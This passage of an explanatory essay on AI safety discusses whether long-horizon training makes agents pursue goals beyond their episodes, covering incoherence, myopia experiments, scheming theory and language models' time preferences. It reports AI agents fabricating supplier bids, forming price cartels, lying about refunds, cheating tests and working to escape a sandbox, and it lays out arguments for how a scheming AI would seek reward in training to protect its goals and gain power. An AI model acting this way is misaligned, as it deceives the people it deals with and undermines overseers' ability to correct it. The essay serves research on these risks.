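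Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure incoherence by having a model attempt the same task many times, usually at least 30. They split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

A model's error consists of bias, the part that is consistent across attempts, and variance, the part that changes between them. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer has zero incoherence.

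Hägele and colleagues found that models were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions, across science questions, coding tasks and safety questions. This also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which had similar average accuracy, so the difficulty of the questions is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But allowing models to reason for longer slightly reduced incoherence in most of them. Attempts may therefore run long partly because the model is confused.

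As models got larger, their incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed constant or rose on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy. This measure of incoherence can rise without a model becoming less reliable, as these made-up figures show.

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Larger | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 80% |

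Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They tested models from 2025 on tasks where they believe the score matched what the designers wanted. They expect bias to matter more where the objective is badly specified, as when an agent optimises for incomplete tests.

Their measure also compares separate attempts, so it doesn't show whether an agent acts with purpose within one of them. If an agent cheats in a quarter of its runs, the measure counts part of its error as variance, even though each exploit could be a deliberate plan of many steps. OpenAI's model worked for an hour on getting out of its sandbox, which is hard to attribute to confusion.

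Results from 2026 on a harder version of the vending test also fit the incoherence explanation less well. This version simulates a full year of running the business and adds difficulties such as adversarial suppliers (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Claude Opus 5 finished a competitive version with a record average balance of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids. It kept the business going for the whole year, and its misconduct served its profits.

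Misconduct fell and then rose again across successive models. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, by Andon Labs, the company behind the test, reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Of these behaviours, Opus 4.8 showed only price-fixing, and less often. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deceptive negotiation returned and that price-fixing cartels formed in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. The simulated year did not get longer between these models, so something other than task length must explain the changes.

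It is also unclear whether these agents were pursuing a wrong goal. Radio Royal reports that Opus 4.6 had instructions to do whatever it takes. An agent that lies to a supplier after such an instruction may be pursuing the goal it was given, but without the limits its designers would have wanted.

### What the comparisons leave mixed together

| Evidence | What varies | What varies with it or could also explain the result |
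|---|---|---|
| SpecBench, larger programs | Task length | Difficulty and tests per line of code |
| SpecBench, stronger models | Capability | Training method |
| SWE-Marathon, different models | Model | Capability, training method and, in some cases, harness |
| OpenAI's internal use | Model and length of its runs | Capability, training method and existing safeguards |
| Vending-Bench 2, successive models | Model | Capability and training method |
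| Hägele and colleagues, same question | Length of an attempt | Confusion that makes the attempt longer |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the discount factor γ or the optimisation horizon. Developers may train newer models on longer tasks, give later rewards more weight and make them more capable in general, all at the same time. Someone who sees only the finished model can't separate the effects of these changes.

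Agents may be less safe on longer tasks because they have more chances to err, or because training credits early steps with later rewards. A developer could test these explanations by training two copies of a model on the same data with different optimisation horizons, then testing both on short and long tasks with equally thorough checks. If the first explanation is right, both copies should do worse on the longer tasks. If the second is right, the copy with the longer optimisation horizon should attempt more exploits that earn reward only after several steps, even on tasks of the same length.

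## Whether the training horizon fixes how far ahead an agent acts

Training two copies of a model with different optimisation horizons would also test the assumption, behind MONA and similar proposals, that an agent trained short-sightedly will act short-sightedly. The argument for this assumption is that training strengthens behaviour that earns more reward within the optimisation horizon. An agent that gives up reward now for a gain beyond the horizon earns less than it could have, so training should weaken that tendency.

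The essay *Open Problems with Myopia* proposes a test in which an agent can press a button to gain 1 point in the current episode but lose 10 in the next. An agent that always presses the button averages −9 points per episode, and one that never presses it averages 0. An agent that counts only the current episode should still press it every time. Not pressing resembles an agent behaving well in training so that it can pursue other aims later, so a designer would want an agent that reliably presses the button.

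The argument applies only to behavior that loses reward during training. If a long-term goal loses the agent no reward within the episode, training will not tend to remove it. The argument can also fail if something other than the agent's own learning algorithm selects among agents.

### A myopic learner that cooperates with itself

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma against their own previous moves. The table gives the reward at each step.

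| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting now earns the agent half a point more than cooperating, whatever it did last time. Cooperating raises its next reward by 1 point, so cooperation is worthwhile if the discount factor γ is above 1/2. At γ = 0 the agent should always defect, even though constant defection earns −0.5 per step and constant cooperation earns 0.

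With γ = 0 and a standard learning algorithm, the agents almost always learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best-performing 20% and varies settings such as the learning rate. In large populations with short intervals, the learners often came to cooperate, even though each still learned with γ = 0.

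The outer loop ranked learners by their reward on the last step of each interval. A learner that had been cooperating got 0 on that step, while one that had been defecting got −0.5, so the outer loop tended to copy the cooperator. Each learner's own algorithm credits a move only with its immediate reward, but the outer loop compares learners with different pasts. That comparison can favour cooperation even when the outer loop selects after every step, as it did in some experiments. A different outer loop, which maximised total reward over several steps, also produced cooperation.

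Without any outer loop, Q-learners with γ = 0 cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. These agents couldn't see their previous move, and because they usually repeated it, their estimates mixed up the effect of cooperating now with the effect of having cooperated before. The agents always learned to defect unless they started with one artificial memory of a bad outcome from defecting and a first step that counted as following cooperation.

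Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so a learner that cooperates benefits whichever learner arrives next. Swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without an outer loop, and no Q-learner came to cooperate most of the time. But with only 10 learners and selection after every step, cooperation still reached 20% in some cases.

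Context swapping failed in a more complicated simulation, in which a news recommender learned to predict which articles users would click on. Recommending a type of article increased users' interest in it, and users who disliked their recommendations came back less often. An outer loop that selected for accuracy made the predictions improve faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Swapping didn't reduce these changes. Krueger and colleagues think it was unsuitable because the copies of the environment diverged, so the best recommendations differed between them. The simulation was designed so that recommendations affected users, so the experiment shows that an outer loop can amplify such effects but not how large they are in real recommenders.

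### Which routes have evidence

*Non-myopia stories*, a 2023 essay, lists six ways an agent could come to care about what happens after its training episode, but only the first has direct experimental support.

| Route | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An outer loop selects agents by longer-run results | Krueger and colleagues' experiments |
| Rewards depend on forecasts of later results | MONA's one-step agents completed longer tasks, but by following an overseer's forecasts |
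| The agent imitates far-sighted people | Language models can play characters, but this doesn't establish lasting goals |
| Goals without a time limit are simpler to learn | Argument only |
| The agent trades with agents at other times | Argument only, and training usually works against it |
| A long-term goal makes the agent score better in training | Argument only |

Engineers also act as an outer loop when they tune settings or choose between versions of a model. For example, a company might train 16 versions on the reward from single conversations but release the one that retains the most subscribers after a month. This could favour a model that encourages users to come back, but only if at least one of the 16 had already learned to do so. *Non-myopia stories* leaves open whether this kind of selection is strong enough to matter.

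The second route can work even if training rewards each episode separately. Suppose a coding agent adds one feature per episode, and a person scores the feature by guessing how many users it will attract. The agent could score well by learning to forecast user growth and choosing features accordingly. It would then consider effects months away, even though it is rewarded immediately. It might instead aim for a high guess from the person, which earns the same reward as long as the guess is accurate. In that case it could also gain by misleading the person, since even an agent with a one-step horizon can have an incentive to influence people.

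Imitation can restore far-sightedness more directly, because a good imitation of a person who plans years ahead will also plan years ahead. If someone asks a language model how a particular executive would run a company, a faithful answer will include the executive's long-term plans. Myopically imitating a person still has some attractive safety properties, according to *Open Problems with Myopia*. For example, the agent would never give the person a simple plan now just to make them easier to imitate later.

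### Predicting the next token

This helps explain why language models that learn to predict one token at a time can produce text that stays coherent over many paragraphs. The people who wrote the training text planned ahead, and a model has to continue their plans to predict it well. During this stage of training, the text already exists, so the model can't improve its later predictions by changing the text to make it easier to predict.

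Training can still reward a model for preparing for later tokens. When a transformer, the usual kind of language model, predicts a token, it can use calculations it made at earlier tokens. Training adjusts those earlier calculations to improve later predictions as well. A model could work out a likely rhyme before it reaches the end of a line, for example. That would show that it computes ahead, but not that it would accept a loss now to bring about a later outcome.

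The incentives change if the model's predictions affect what it sees next. *Non-myopia stories* gives the example of a model whose performance determines which documents it receives. Such a model might improve its overall score by doing badly at first to get easier documents. When developers train a model by reinforcement learning on whole answers or tasks, its early tokens also affect its later situation and reward, so its optimisation horizon extends beyond a single token.

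### Myopic agents that refrain for other reasons

An agent that counts only the current episode might still have a reason not to press the button: its nearly identical predecessor probably made the same choice. If both pressed, it gets 1 − 10 = −9, and if both refrained, it gets 0. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its predecessor's would refrain, even though it cannot change what the predecessor did. *Open Problems with Myopia* calls this superrationality. Krueger and colleagues' Q-learners behaved similarly without this reasoning.

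Training usually works against superrational agents, because refraining always earns 1 point less in the current episode than pressing. *Non-myopia stories* notes exceptions for agents that have finished training and for cases where superrational reasoning increases the training reward.

An agent may also be unsure which step it is on. Suppose pressing the button gives 1 point now and takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is already past that step will refrain, even though it cares only about its own immediate reward. In a February 2026 post, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raises the related possibility that people or AIs might influence a reward-seeking model by promising to reward its present actions much later, or by running many copies of it in simulations with different rewards. Developers have fairly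 tight control over the rewards in training, but they can't stop others from making such offers.

*Open Problems with Myopia* suggests building agents that ignore these considerations, for instance by always defecting against copies of themselves. But an agent that knows it is losing points this way may have a reason to change how it makes decisions.

### Goals that reach beyond the episode

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers AIs whose goals extend beyond the training episode. Such an AI might seek high reward during training because scoring badly would likely leave it with less power to pursue its goal afterwards. Carlsmith uses the term "schemers" for AIs that seek reward in order to gain power for themselves or other AIs. The argument doesn't depend on a particular goal, because power is useful for many goals.

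This explains why an AI with a long-term goal might do well in training, but not how it acquired the goal. *Non-myopia stories* describes one possible answer, from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. In its example, an AI earns a reward for each stamp it collects in a day but has learned to care only about blue ones. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that it can find either 5 blue stamps by ignoring other colours or 10 stamps, 3 of them blue, by collecting every colour.

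| What the AI cares about | What it collects in training | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Blue stamps today | 5 blue stamps | 5 |
| Blue stamps indefinitely | 10 stamps, including 3 blue | 10 |
| All stamps today | 10 stamps, including 3 blue | 10 |

The AI with the indefinite goal gives up 2 blue stamps today so that training won't change what it cares about. If it expects to collect 1,000 blue stamps after training, the sacrifice is worthwhile when it raises the AI's chance of keeping the goal by more than 0.2 percentage points. Training that rewards only one day's stamps could therefore favour a goal that extends beyond that day.

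But training could achieve the same reward by teaching the AI to care about all stamps, as the table's last row shows. Hubinger replies that extending an existing goal may be easier than correcting it, especially if the intended goal is complicated. This is more plausible for an instruction such as "help your operator", which covers many different tasks, than for stamps. The argument also requires the AI to understand that it is in training and that a high score will protect its goal. Until it understands this, caring about later stamps earns it no extra reward. Giving up blue stamps is also pointless if training will change the AI's goal regardless of its score.

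Good behaviour in training can have other causes. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes schemers from AIs that seek reward or deployment for its own sake, and from AIs with a mixture of motives that produces the same behaviour. If all three earn the same reward, developers can't tell from the reward alone which one training has produced. A long-term goal might also appear only after training. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, an unusually ambitious task could lead one copy of a model to adopt such a goal, which might then spread to other copies through persistent memory or shared context.

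A long optimisation horizon doesn't guarantee long-term goals. In the comments on *Non-myopia stories*, one reader argues that training a stamp collector would produce an agent that repeats whatever behaviour led to stamps in the past, without necessarily comparing future outcomes. Another replies that an agent that plans will do better because it can adapt before it suffers a loss.

The two explanations predict different behaviour in new situations. Suppose training over a long horizon has taught a robot to recharge whenever its battery falls to 20%, and the robot then finds out that its task ends in one minute. It would stop recharging if it had been planning for future power, but would continue if it had only learned the habit.

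### Asking language models about money

Researchers usually measure time preferences by offering a choice between money now and more money later. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), every language model tested discounted future money more steeply than people do. More recent models often look patient. *EconEvals* (2025) offered 16 models $100 now or a larger amount one month to five years later. The interest rates that best fitted their choices ranged from 3.8% a year for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At these rates, a payment loses half its value if it is delayed by about 18 years for GPT-5 mini and about 6 years for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

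Those delays are far longer than a typical training episode, but they aren't evidence of goals that reach years ahead. The prompt asked the models to choose on behalf of a user, and the implied rates resemble ordinary interest rates. A model could use knowledge of finance to give these answers without having any goal involving the money. When the prompt stated the interest rate a user wanted, the models *EconEvals* tested this way followed it at least 94% of the time on average.

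In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a questionnaire designed for people and found discount rates three to eight times lower than the human average. At those rates, a payment loses half its value when delayed by about 77 days for people and 8 to 20 months for the models. These models were still much less patient than those in *EconEvals*, though the two papers used different models and methods.

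Many models also answer inconsistently. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and other amounts later closely followed a hyperbolic discount curve. But Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, found that GPT-4o gave scattered answers and became less patient when they told it to be future-oriented. Of the 12 models they tested, only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini, both reasoning models, came close to adjusting as instructed. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models didn't show the expected pattern of waiting more often when the later reward was larger and the delay was shorter.

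*Utility Engineering* found that hyperbolic discount curves fitted larger models better, and concluded that these models place considerable weight on the future. But the shape of the curve doesn't determine how patient a model is. A hyperbolic discounter with a rate of 10% a month values a payment five years away at 14% of its face value, while an exponential discounter with a rate of 1% a month values it at 55%. The study also excluded models with inconsistent answers from its main analysis.

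Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested whether models could apply a deadline. They offered $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, and specified when the outcome would matter. With a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 would arrive in time. The small model they studied most closely, Qwen3-4B, still chose the ten-year option about half the time, mostly because of the order in which the options appeared. Several leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. These models can therefore use a stated horizon, but the test doesn't show which horizon they would use if nobody stated one.

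The researchers also used a simple classifier to tell short-term from long-term choices based on the internal activity of one layer of Qwen3-4B, with 99% accuracy. Changing the activity in an earlier layer multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, but the same method had much less effect in the layer where the classifier worked best. A classifier can therefore find information about time that has little influence on what the model does.

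### Testing what an agent will give up

A better measurement would use something the agent already pursues without prompting, such as its score on a task. The experimenter would let the agent give up some of that score for a benefit that arrives after the episode, then vary the delay. In a control condition, the same sacrifice would bring no later benefit. If the agent made the sacrifice for benefits up to ten episodes away but not for equally large ones 100 episodes away, its goal horizon would probably lie between the two. The prompt shouldn't mention patience, since the agent might then act the way the experimenter seems to want.

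The test would also have to rule out accidental cooperation like that of Krueger and colleagues' Q-learners. In their game, the experimenter could do this by showing the agent its previous move. A learner with γ = 0 could then learn that defecting earns more after either move, while a far-sighted agent would still have a reason to cooperate.

A sacrifice during training is harder to interpret, because the agent may be seeking the reward itself or something it hopes to gain later. In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a test of whether models seek reward. They gave models contrasting beliefs about what a grader rewards and checked whether the models' behaviour changed to match. A change would show that a model responds to the grader, but the model might do so because it values approval or because it wants to avoid modification and gain influence later.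 The follow-up post *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* discusses models that please their overseers now to accomplish something else later, and whether reward-seeking models are harder to align. Varying both what the grader rewards and when the later benefit arrives would help separate the two motives.
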